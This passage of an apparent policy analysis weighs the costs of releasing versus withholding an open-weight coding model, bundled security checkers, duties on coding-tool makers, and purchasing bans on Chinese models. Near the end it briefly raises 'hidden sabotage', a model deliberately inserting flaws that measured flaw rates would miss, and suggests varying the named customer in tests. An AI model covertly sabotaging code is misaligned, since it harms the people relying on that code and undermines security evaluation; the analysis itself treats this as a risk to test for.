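| Ban purchases of the model for sensitive work | The replacement has a 15% flaw rate | −1.0 | The replacement has a 30% flaw rate | +0.5 |

Whether withholding a model reduces the loss depends on what its users do instead. If more than about 77% of them fall back on the older open model, the loss rises. In the favourable case, withholding saves 2.75 million dollars, but 10,000 shops go unbuilt. If those shops would have been worth more than 275 dollars each on average, their lost value exceeds the saving, even before counting what other users pay for the closed model. Withholding could make sense for a model far worse than anything its users would switch to, but the measured differences between current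 flagships are not that large.

Published scores help only if someone acts on them. A few users switching models saves little, but a test that costs 75 dollars in queries pays for itself if it prevents a single flaw. The gain would be bigger if a developer trained the model to do better to avoid publishing a bad score. Cutting the flaw rate from 25% to 20% before release would save 2.5 million dollars and would also protect people who run the weights on a laptop. But if a misleading score led 10% of users to choose the model with a 30% flaw rate, the loss would rise by 250,000 dollars.

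How much a bundled checker saves depends most on how many people use it. Anyone can download the weights without the checker, and someone who publishes a derivative may leave it out. The catch rate matters almost as much. If 40% of users ran the checker, it would save about $4 million at the 79% catch rate measured for Meta's detector, but only $1.25 million if it caught a quarter of the flaws.

A duty on hosts and coding tool makers to run the same checker could reach more people, because users wouldn't have to install it. If it covered 80,000 shops, it would be worthwhile as long as checking cost less than $62.50 per shop. Tool makers are better placed than hosts to check code, since a host sees the model's answers but often not the project they end up in. The duty wouldn't help a freelancer who runs a model at home without a coding tool, so its value depends on how common that is, and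 nobody has good figures.

The duty would also apply to code from the closed model and the older open one, so checking code downstream can partly make up for a wrong release decision. If the checks removed 40% of the loss whichever model people used, the gap in losses between releasing and withholding would shrink from $2.75 million to $1.65 million.

Whether a purchasing ban makes code safer depends on what the buyer uses instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's working CWEval programs were insecure about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and a contractor that gave up a Chinese model might switch to either. A model's country is a poor guide to how secure its code is. There may be other reasons for a ban, such as hidden sabotage, which would not show up in a measured flaw rate and so can't be ruled out with the formula.

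The House chairs also recommend that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically, according to Smalley. If agencies tested the security of the models' code, varied the customer named in the prompts and ran the same tests on American models, a contractor could find out whether the replacement was any safer before paying to switch.
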